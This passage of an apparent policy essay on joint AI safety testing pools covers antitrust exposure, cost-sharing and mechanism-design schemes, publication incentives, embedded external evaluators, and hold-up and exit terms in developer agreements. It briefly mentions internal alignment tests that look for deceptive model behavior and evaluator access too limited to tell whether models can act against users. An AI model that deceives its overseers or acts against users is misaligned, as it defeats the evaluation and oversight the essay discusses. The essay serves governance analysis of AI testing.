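Refusing to certify a rival's product can lead to an antitrust claim. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had denied its heater a seal of approval after tests that were not objective, and that utilities in the association would not supply gas to heaters without the seal. The Court held that this was a valid antitrust complaint. Because the utilities' refusal was central to the case, developers that only publish test results are in a safer position than developers that also agree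 with cloud companies to deny computing power to uncertified models.

These cases also bear on late-entry fees, which a pool may need to discourage developers from waiting for others to build a facility. A fee resembles the terms in *Terminal Railroad* if it covers a fair share of what the founders spent and every latecomer pays it, but it resembles the one in *Associated Press* if it applies only to the members' closest rivals. The Court did not set a formula for a reasonable fee, but a pool could not easily defend every amount in the economic range for C's bill, which runs from $16 million to $45 million. Its lawyers could more easily justify a fee based on documented costs than one based on the sales C would lose by staying out.

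Members cannot count on safety to justify a restriction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent courts from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits. A pool can avoid much of this difficulty by defending a security rule as necessary for the joint work, since members would not hand over unreleased models to a body whose other members were careless with them.

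### Legal protection already available

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge research and production ventures under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement are also liable only for the actual damage they cause, instead of the usual three times that amount, but the notice does not make an illegal agreement legal. Partners must name the parties, describe the venture's aims and report later changes in membership.

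Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this route will seldom help AI developers, because urgent security work does not fit formal contracts. That is a good objection when an engineer finds a flaw and wants to call a competitor the next day, but it is weaker for a permanent testing body, which would need a written agreement on fees and membership anyway.

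The Act does not protect exchanges of cost, sales or price information that the venture does not reasonably need. This limit affects how members divide the bill, because the cost-sharing rules require figures for what each developer would pay alone. Disclosing testing costs is easier to justify than disclosing the cost of serving a customer. Even so, developers could send their figures to an outside accountant, who would tell each of them only its own fee.

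In 2004, Congress extended the limit on damages to standards organizations, including their work checking products against a standard. To qualify, an organization needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal, and decisions by consensus. The protection covers the organization but not the participating companies, so members of an evaluation body could still face triple damages even if the body did not.

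The Defense Production Act offers broader protection but gives the government much more control. The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defense. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. Participants can use the agreement as a defense against antitrust claims. The US government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests using it for a temporary AI standards body until Congress passes a law. Such an agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it, so it suits a trial period better than a long lease on a testing facility.

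A pool operating in Europe must also comply with EU law. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a standard as normally harmless if any competitor can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and access is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that fails one of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the companies that set it must assess its effects on competition. If developers agreed not to release uncertified models, following the standard would no longer be voluntary. A separate EU exemption for joint research generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, a limit the leading developers may exceed.

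### Guidance and exemptions in 2026

US developers have had little official advice to work from. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. On February 23, 2026, they opened an inquiry into a replacement, covering subjects from joint licensing to data sharing, Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports. Several groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include AI safety. The institute wanted "safe harbors", descriptions of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in November experts on the Chamber's panel were still calling for guidance on AI.

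Developers can ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. That is too slow for an urgent security flaw, though probably not for a charter that takes a year to negotiate. Agency guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments.

In September 2026, after several AI executives had publicly backed a slower pace of development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Although the case isn't about shared testing, a pool that could delay a member's release would be open to a similar claim, since an agreement to hold back products restricts output.

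The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create an exemption from competition law. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the bill in July, with a companion effort in the House. It would let competitors exchange information and "assistance" to deal with six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons and the loss of human control over a system. Assistance includes hardware, software, data and personnel, so the exemption could cover shared testers and perhaps shared processors. Competitors could also agree to delay a release if they first notified the Justice Department.

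The bill would give less protection to a pool's admission and fee rules. Its exemption for sharing information and assistance does not permit boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, so an excluded developer could still sue. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that security was their "exclusive purpose", meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of the activity served another aim. Partners that cooperate largely to save money might fail that test and have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, under which lower costs count in their favor.

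Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). A Just Security article also argues for it in detail, though its writers had advised the sponsors. The article points to cybersecurity, where the agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate information sharing, but companies remained unsure and Congress had to pass an exemption the next year.

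*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Support for the idea became harder to win in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown. By October the Trump administration was calling the industry's request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A month earlier, an official had been more open to persuasion, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

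The Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of experts about coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is much riskier legally than joint testing. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt answers to requests for an opinion. One thought a standards organization could deal with safety concerns under existing law. A pool that tests models, publishes its admission rules and leaves release decisions to each developer probably does not need an exemption to operate, though it might want one to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

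### Do common standards protect incumbents?

Speaking personally, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

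A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its rivals more. Suppose every developer has to run tests that cost $40 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 40% for one with sales of $100 million. If the requirement keeps out a newcomer that would have reduced the large company's profit by $60 million a year, the large company gains $20 million a year overall.

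Companies have used safety standards to shut out rivals before. In the early 1980s, the US association that writes the model electrical code considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Anyone who paid could join the association, so makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading producer of steel conduit could be liable under antitrust law.

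Smaller AI developers have reason to worry about being left out. In the summer of 2026, leading companies agreed with the White House on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish it, so much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who would get early access to them, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Just Security points out that the Frontier Model Forum also has no startups among its members. A developer that is absent when others write the rules cannot object to a test that favors their models over its own, though neither example shows that the large companies set out to harm small ones.

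Defenders of common standards can reply that a pool should admit every developer that meets published conditions and charge small ones less. In the running example, all but $1 million of what C adds to the joint bill is for work specific to its own models. A and B could therefore charge C as little as $1 million towards shared costs and be no worse off than they were as a pair. Under the Shapley value, C contributes $6.2 million to shared costs.

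But even with that very low fee, C's total bill is $16 million, because it still has to pay for testing its own models. Scaled fees remove the barrier to joining the pool, but C still bears most of the cost of meeting the pool's standard. If the standard is voluntary, C can decide whether the certificate is worth the money. If C cannot sell its models without the certificate, somebody has to subsidize its tests or exempt it from some of them. If A and B funded the subsidy, they would pay more than they would as a pair, so they might leave.

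A threshold can help by exempting developers whose models are unlikely to be dangerous. Thomas proposes that a standards body cover developers with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and argues that taking part costs little compared with training at that scale. This argument is persuasive for a startup that trains its own frontier model, but less so for one that cheaply adapts an existing model, if a later threshold based on capability covers it. Thomas would make a government supervisor responsible for the boundary, recognizing that incumbents would want to draw it in their own favor.

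Open admission and scaled fees therefore address the complaint that a pool shuts out its members' rivals. The pool's tests could still be harder than safety requires, and scaled fees can make control of the tests more contentious, since companies that pay most of the bill may expect most of the votes. Separating fees from votes would weaken their case for that control. Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, partly to reduce any one developer's financial leverage, and would give independent members a majority on its board. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will face suspicion that its tests are harder than safety requires if its founders write them before smaller developers can join.

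## What happens when developers cannot see each other's costs and risks?

In the bargains between A, B and C, every developer knew what the others would pay to test alone. In practice, a developer knows only its own figure and can gain by misreporting it.

Suppose A and B both keep testing in-house while they negotiate, and will share the saving from joint testing equally. Testing alone costs A $60 million and B $40 million, while joint testing costs $80 million in total. The saving is $20 million, so B should pay $30 million. If B convinces A that it could test alone for $34 million, B's share falls to $27 million. A can likewise claim that testing alone would cost it $50 million. If both do this, joint testing appears to save only $4 million. If they understate their costs by another $4 million in total, it will seem to save nothing, and the talks may end.

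Developers can also play down how much they want the results. A developer that calls testing a formality may pay less for a facility it will use as much as anyone else. If every developer does this, nobody builds the facility. Economists have therefore looked for procedures under which participants gain more by being honest than by bluffing.

### A facility worth 30 or 70

Two developers are deciding whether to build a testing facility that costs $90 million. Each values it at either $30 million or $70 million, with equal probability, and only that developer knows which. The values are independent, so a developer cannot infer the other's value from its own. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

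| Values | Chance | Combined value | Gain from building |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both 70 | 1 in 4 | 140 | 50 |
| One 70, one 30 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 10 |
| Both 30 | 1 in 4 | 60 | −30 |

Building is worthwhile in three cases out of four. But if each developer must pay $45 million and either can refuse, they build in only one, when both values are high.

They could instead pay according to the values they report. If one reports $70 million and the other $30 million, the first pays $60 million and the second $30 million. If both report $70 million, each pays $45 million. An honest developer with a high value gains $25 million if the other's value is also high and $10 million if it is low, for an average of $17.5 million. If it claims a low value, it gets the facility only half the time, but when it does, it pays $30 million and gains $40 million. Its average gain is then $20 million, so it will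 lie. If both developers have high values and both lie, they lose a facility worth $140 million to them.

No other way of dividing the cost solves the problem. By the revelation principle, any bargaining procedure leads to the same results as some scheme in which the developers report their values to a mediator and have no reason to lie. So it is enough to calculate the most a mediator could collect while giving developers no reason to lie and still building whenever that is worthwhile.

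A developer that places a low value on the facility gets it only when the other developer's value is high, which happens half the time. Its average benefit is $15 million, so it will pay no more than that on average. A developer with a high value always gets the facility, which is worth $70 million to it. If it claimed a low value, it would get the facility half the time, for an average benefit of $35 million, and pay at most $15 million on average. It would gain at least $20 million from that claim, so the mediator can charge it no more than $50 million.

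Each developer therefore pays at most $32.5 million on average, and the two together pay at most $65 million. Building in three cases out of four costs an average of $67.5 million, so any voluntary scheme that does this without outside money falls short by at least $2.5 million on average.

A simple rule works when the pool costs $80 million. The average cost is $60 million because the pool isn't built if both developers report low values. If both report high values, each pays $40 million. If only one does, it pays $50 million and the other pays $30 million. A developer with a high value gains $25 million on average by reporting it honestly and $20 million by reporting a low one. The same kind of rule works up to a cost of about $86.7 million.

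The developers can still do fairly well at $90 million if they are willing to abandon some worthwhile projects. Under the best voluntary scheme, they always build when both values are high. When only one is high, they draw lots, with a five-in-six chance of building. A developer that understates its value risks losing the facility in the draw, and that risk is just large enough to deter it. Their combined gain averages $16.7 million, compared with $17.5 million if they built whenever it was worthwhile. However, they must give up a $10 million gain whenever the draw goes against them, and if they expect to reopen the deal afterwards, they again have a reason to understate their values.

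### What the general theorems say

Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) proves a similar result for a buyer and a seller of a single object. Without a subsidy from outside the deal, no procedure can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The result assumes that each party knows only its own valuation, can refuse to trade after learning it, and cares only about its average gain in money. It also assumes that the two valuations are independent and that each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, with the two ranges overlapping.

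Suppose B owns a secure laboratory that A wants to buy. Each values it at between zero and $12 million, with every value equally likely. Both name a price, and if A's offer is at least as high as B's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, scaled to these figures, B asks for two-thirds of its own valuation plus $3 million, and A offers two-thirds of its own valuation plus $1 million. If the laboratory is worth $3 million to B and $5 million to A, B asks for $5 million, A offers about $4.3 million, and there is no sale.

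A and B trade only if A's value is at least $3 million higher than B's. This rules out 44% of worthwhile sales, but those sales would produce the smallest gains, so the parties still get 84% of the possible gain. No other voluntary procedure gives a higher average gain. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to pay an average of $2 million, which is as much as the parties would expect to gain from efficient trade.

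The theorem does not cover the 30-or-70 facility, so that case needed its own calculation. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 always produces the efficient outcome. The theorem also depends on its assumption about money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade can be possible when a party's wealth affects how much it will pay for the object.

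*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. If each party's value for the project is private and independent of the others', the chance that they agree to an efficient project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

To see why, suppose the facility's cost rises with membership, at $45 million per developer, and the possible values stay the same. The table compares how often the facility is worth building with how often the developers build it under the voluntary scheme that gives them the largest combined gain.

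| Developers | Cost ($ million) | Worth building | Built under the best voluntary scheme |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 90 | 75% | 67% |
| 6 | 270 | 66% | 42% |
| 12 | 540 | 81% | 23% |

In a group of twelve, one developer's report seldom decides whether the project goes ahead. A developer therefore risks little by understating its value, and the mediator has to let developers with high values keep more of their gain. But if the cost stays at $90 million, adding a third developer removes the problem, because each pays $30 million, which even a developer with a low value will accept, and nobody has to report a value.

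Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, find that the outcome depends on whether a project's cost grows more slowly or more quickly than the square root of the number of members. If it grows more slowly, a suitable voluntary scheme almost always provides the project in a very large group. If it grows more quickly, the chance of providing the project falls to zero as the group grows. Test design is close to the favorable case, and a pool can bill each member directly for work specific to its model. A shared facility that needs more space and staff for every added member would be the most difficult case.

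Mailath and Postlewaite's result also depends on independent values. AI developers read much of the same research and sell to similar customers, so when one badly wants better tests, others are likely to want them too. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, studied residents who can demand compensation for a polluting plant and may exaggerate the harm. If the true harms are related, a mediator can check each claim against the rest. In one of the paper's schemes, residents who report high harm receive compensation only if everyone reports high harm. Large groups can then reach the efficient decision if the mediator can use surpluses in some cases to cover losses in others. Similarly, an evaluation pool might give a discount to a developer that reports a low value only when its rivals also report low values.

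### Payments that reward honesty

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, a developer does best by reporting what the facility is truly worth to it, whatever the others report. Each developer pays only the part of the cost that the others' reported values do not cover, so its own report affects whether the facility goes ahead but not the price it pays.

The scheme builds the $90 million facility when it is worth building and lets developers refuse to take part, but their payments don't cover its cost. A developer pays $20 million if its partner reports a value of $70 million, and $60 million if its partner reports $30 million. If both report $70 million, the pool collects $40 million and is $50 million short. If only one does, it collects $80 million and is $10 million short. The average shortfall is $17.5 million. A mediator that knows $30 million and $70 million are the only possible values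 can charge more and reduce the average shortfall to $2.5 million, but no lower.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed expected-externality payments, which cover the whole cost. If the two developers build, each pays $45 million. Each also receives from the other the average benefit that its report brings to the other. If a developer reports a value of $70 million, they always build, and the other gains $25 million or loses $15 million after paying its share, for an average gain of $5 million. If it reports $30 million, they build only if the other's value is high, which gives the other an average gain of $12.5 million.

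These payments cancel out, so the pool needs no outside money. Each developer does best by being honest if it expects the other to be honest. But a developer that already knows its value is low expects to lose $3.75 million and would refuse to take part. Other balanced schemes can reduce that loss to $1.25 million, but none can eliminate it and still have the developers build whenever building is worthwhile. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) makes the same point about voluntary participation.

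An outside funder could fill the gap by paying $10 million towards the facility whenever both developers report high values. Each developer would then pay $40 million, and one with a high value would do as well by being honest as by bluffing. The funder would pay one time in four, for an average of $2.5 million. A slightly larger payment would make honesty strictly better.

A funder with a limited budget also has to consider the worst case. In the sale of the laboratory, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments cost the funder $2 million on average but could cost it $12 million. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) adjusts the charges for taking part so that the funder pays at most $3 million. The average stays the same, and each party still does best by being honest.

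If membership is compulsory, the terms don't have to satisfy a developer with a low value. A government could require both developers to join and then use expected-externality payments. Ordering them to build and split the cost equally would be worse than leaving them alone, because they would build even when both values were low. The table shows their combined average gain, in millions of dollars, after deducting any subsidy.

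| Arrangement | Chance of building | Average gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compulsory building with equal shares | 100% | 10.0 |
| Voluntary equal shares | 25% | 12.5 |
| Best voluntary scheme without a subsidy | 67% | 16.7 |
| Voluntary scheme with a subsidy | 75% | 17.5 |
| Compulsory expected-externality payments | 75% | 17.5 |

Developers could get the same result without a government by signing before they know their values. Each would then expect to gain $8.75 million from expected-externality payments and would agree to join. Le and colleagues find that charges for joining can eliminate deficits in projects like this one if the expected combined value exceeds the cost, as it does here (100 against 90). A charter covering several future models could use this approach, since no developer knows exactly which tests it will want in three years. It would work only if members could not leave after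 learning that their value was low.

### Secrets, bad results and refusals

A test can also give evaluators information that a developer may want to hide, including how it trained the model, capabilities that rivals don't yet know about, and where the safeguards fail. This information could leak, and even accurate results could make the model look bad. A developer can avoid both risks by refusing the test, but customers may then suspect that the model would have done badly.

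Suppose five developers have tested their own models, and publishing the results would bring them sales of $100 million, $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. Customers know that everyone has results, and they treat each silent developer as an average member of the silent group. If nobody published, each would sell $60 million, so the two safest developers would do better by publishing. The average for the other three would then fall to $40 million, so the third would do better by publishing too, and then the fourth. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the developer with the worst result is silent, and customers can infer that its result is the worst.

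If publishing also exposes secrets worth $25 million, the two safest developers still publish, but the other three do not, because the third would keep only $35 million by publishing and gets $40 million by staying silent. Customers can no longer tell whether a silent developer has a dangerous model or an adequate one with valuable secrets to protect. If better security cut the loss to $5 million, all but the last developer would publish again. Secure testing therefore makes it safer for a developer to accept testing and also more damaging to refuse it.

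This pressure also depends on customers knowing that results exist. A developer that has never run a test can truthfully say it has nothing to publish, so it may prefer not to test. A pool can address this by having members agree, before any testing begins, to publish their results. A developer is more likely to accept that rule for a model it has not yet trained than for one it already suspects will do badly.

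### How much access evaluators get

Agreements between individual developers and outside evaluators show how much developers are willing to reveal. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organization Apollo Research. Apollo argues that this testing misses dangers that arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and that it reveals little about the company's own monitoring. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had criticized such late testing in January 2025.

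In September 2026, frontier companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep editorial control, disclose what access they had, and never accept payment that depends on their findings.

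By mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

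OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception.

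*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for handling secrecy and bad results. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers can then draw conclusions from it, much as customers do in the example.

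NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users. The public knows about these limits partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain them.

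These agreements are between one developer and evaluators that do not build competing models. A developer that restricts these evaluators' access would probably be at least as cautious with a body that its rivals help to run. A pool could reassure the developer by keeping members' staff away from one another's models and results. The pool would also need to settle who pays and appoints the evaluators.

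### Testing and billing without exposing secrets

Where a test runs determines whose secrets are at risk. If evaluators work on the developer's premises, the model stays there, but the developer may see the pool's private questions and train later models on them. If the developer sends its model to the pool, the questions are safer but the model is more exposed. A computer that neither side controls could run the test and release only the agreed scores, but both sides would still have to trust whoever built and operates it. Evaluators in the 2026 pilots also examine training records and talk to engineers, which they could not do if they received only scores.

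A pool has a similar problem when it sets fees. Computing expenditure may be a reasonable fee base, but Anthropic lists computing information among the things it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. An independent auditor could check the figures privately, yet the fee itself might reveal them. If members pay 0.1% of their computing expenditure and C's fee is $6 million, everyone who sees the bill knows that C spends $6 billion. In a pool of two, each member can work out the other's fee by subtracting its own from the total. Broad fee bands reveal less, but they give a member near a boundary more reason to understate its spending.

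The auditor also needs the power to impose penalties. At a fee rate of 0.1%, a developer that hides $2 billion of spending saves $2 million a year. If the auditor examines one member in five each year and always finds hidden spending, back fees and fines must total more than $10 million to make cheating unprofitable. The pool can avoid such audits for costs that depend on use, because it can count the tests it runs.

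Auditors cannot check everything a developer reports. They can verify what it spent on testing last year and, less reliably, estimate what testing alone would cost it next year. They cannot observe how much it fears an accident or wants a certificate, so it can still bluff about both. Developers gain less from bluffing if the pool bases its fees on verified costs and use, but those fees may charge some members more than testing is worth to them.

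## Should members be free to leave, and can a promise to stay be enforced?

A fee that suits a developer when it joins may not suit it three years later, because membership changes what the developer could do on its own. Some members learn to manage without the pool, while others come to depend on it.

### How membership changes the alternatives

Under the Shapley value, A pays $46.2 million a year, whereas testing alone would cost it $60 million. Suppose A's engineers then learn enough from the joint work to test alone for $45 million. A would save $1.2 million a year by leaving, but B and C's combined bill would rise from $49.8 million to $60 million. A's threat to leave is therefore credible, and B and C would do better to cut its bill to $45 million than to let it leave.

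An exit fee of $5 million removes the threat in the short run, because leaving would cost A more than it saves in the first year. But A would pay the fee once and save $1.2 million every year, so it would come out ahead after a little over four years.

The members could instead set the fee at what A's departure would cost the others, which is $10.2 million for each year left on the contract. A would then leave only if it could test alone for less than $36 million a year. In that case, its departure would also lower the three developers' combined cost, because they pay $96 million a year together and B and C would pay $60 million as a pair. If A could test alone for $35 million, it would save $1 million a year after paying the fee, and B and C would lose nothing. A fee of $20 million a year would keep A in the pool even at that price, unless the others agreed to reduce it.

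Dependence on the pool weakens a member's bargaining position. Suppose C disbands its testing team after joining and would need $50 million instead of $30 million to restart and test alone for a year. If A and B negotiate as one party and split the gain equally with C, C's bill rises from $23 million to $33 million.

A formula gives C only partial protection. If the pool recalculates the Shapley value with C's new stand-alone cost, and no other group's cost changes, C's bill rises from $21.2 million to $27.8 million. Once A could test alone for $45 million, the same calculation would cut A's bill to $41.2 million, and B and C would each pay $2.5 million more. Annual recalculation therefore lowers bills for members that learn from the pool and raises them for members that rely on it. The charter could avoid this by using each member's stand-alone cost from the year it joined, though those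 figures would become less realistic over time.

### Hold-up and the length of an agreement

Economists call C's problem hold-up. A party commits itself to a relationship in a way it cannot easily undo, and its partners then use the next negotiation to take part of the benefit. A contract that settled every future fee and duty would prevent this, but real contracts are incomplete. They leave some matters open because nobody can foresee them, or because no court could check whether a party had done its part. A pool cannot list today the tests its members will need in four years, and a judge would struggle to tell whether a member had lent its best testers. Members therefore have to renegotiate the terms while the contract is running or when it expires.

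Much of the harm comes from worthwhile investments that members don't make. Suppose C could spend $12 million on a secure link to the pool's facility. The link would cut the cost of testing C's models by $5 million a year for four years, but it would be useless outside the pool. C keeps the whole saving until the members next set their fees, and after that the three members share it equally. If they reset fees every year, C keeps $5 million in the first year and $1.7 million in each of the next three, for a total of $10 million, so it doesn't build the link. If they fix fees for two years at a time, C keeps $13.3 million and builds it.

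*Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) finds a similar effect in a model of climate treaties. Countries agree to limit their emissions, but each decides alone how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to make larger cuts in the next agreement. Because countries expect this, they invest too little when an agreement is short or close to expiring.

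A series of short agreements can even leave everyone worse off than no agreement. In *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), countries that expect a treaty to limit the damage from emissions have another reason not to invest in technology. The lost investment can outweigh the benefit of lower emissions when there are many countries, investment is expensive and the technology lasts a long time. Developers might likewise stop improving their own tests if they expected a new bargain every year.

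Very long agreements have a different problem, because nobody knows which terms will make sense decades from now. Harstad finds that agreements should last longer when hold-up does more harm, and be shorter when the future is more uncertain. The Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years and its second lasted eight, while countries update their pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years. Five years is a long time to keep the same test of AI models, but a reasonable time to commit to a secure building. A pool could therefore have members commit to five years of facility costs and review the tests annually.

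It could also avoid a single expiry date. *The Dynamics of Productive Assets, Contract Duration and Holdup* examines farmers who rent land and have little reason to improve soil they may soon lose. The paper's solution is a sequence of overlapping fixed-term contracts. Developers could similarly sign the next five-year contract at the end of the third year.

### Renegotiating while the old terms apply

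The members also have to decide what happens if they fail to agree on new terms. If the contract simply lapses, a member that has invested heavily in the pool has the most to lose. In Harstad's model, countries do better if the old limits stay in force until they agree on new ones. The old limits should be strict, because countries that have invested can live with them and so bargain from a stronger position than countries that struggle to meet them and badly need a new deal. Countries then invest the ideal amount and relax the limits to the ideal level when they renegotiate.

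Harstad (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, notes that countries repeatedly make ambitious promises and later relax them, which outsiders could mistake for weakness. Harstad suggests that climate negotiators could learn from trade agreements, which typically last a long time but allow renegotiation.

An evaluation pool could adopt a demanding testing standard that takes effect in three years unless members agree on another. A developer that had prepared for that standard would lose little if the talks failed. But the model assumes that countries always reach an efficient new agreement. Developers that hide their costs from one another might not reach one, and would then have to follow a standard that none of them wanted.

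### Does easy exit bring in more members?

A developer that is unsure whether the pool will suit it has good reason to want an easy way out. Suppose there is an even chance that, after one year, C will change its models so much that the pool's tests are useless to it and it has to spend $30 million a year on its own tests. If C can leave freely, it expects to save $17.7 million over three years by joining. If it has to pay its annual fee of $21.2 million for all three years, it expects to lose $3.5 million, so it stays out. With an exit fee of $5 million, it expects to save $15.2 million, so a moderate exit fee need not deter it.

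The right to leave also protects C from bad terms. If C can leave for free, the others cannot charge it more than its stand-alone cost of $30 million. With a $5 million exit fee, they could charge it up to $35 million in a year before leaving that year would save it money. A charter could limit this by waiving the exit fee for any member that leaves because the others changed the fee base against its vote.

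But a developer may also refuse to join because it fears that the others will leave. B could hesitate to share a five-year lease with A if A could walk away after three months. Evidence from treaties suggests that this concern matters. According to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005), withdrawal clauses are pervasive, so countries rarely have to choose between joining forever and staying out. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that countries are more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods, and that they prefer wording similar to what they have accepted before. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) argues that the strictness of exit clauses in investment treaties depends on how uncertain a country's domestic situation is and how much the parties need to reassure one another that they will keep their promises.

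The length of the commitment can also affect membership. In one version of the climate model, a coalition that is missing a member signs only a short agreement, so that it can make a better one when that member returns. Countries invest little under the short agreement, which also hurts the country that stayed out. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formulas in Harstad's 2024 survey allow stable coalitions of up to six countries if investing is 1.5 times as costly as using less energy, in the model's units, and up to twelve if it is 1.1 times as costly. The usual limit is three. However, the survey cites later work in which a different order of events removes hold-up, and coalitions become small again.

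A pool could copy this by offering a five-year contract if every leading developer joined and a one-year contract otherwise. The threat of a shorter contract would work only on a developer that benefited from the members' investments while outside the pool.

Developers have already negotiated exit terms in contracts to rent computing power from one another, although these contracts are not pools. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which also develops AI models, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's," according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

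The companies later expanded the deal and kept the 90-day notice period, but they postponed the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. By November, the agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, as Kowalski (2026) reports in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

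Under these contracts, nobody can leave during an initial period, but afterwards anyone can leave on short notice. The companies have promised to spend far less than the headline totals. At full delivery, Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month, so once it can give notice, it is committed to only about $9 billion at any time.

### Would an agreement among everyone last?

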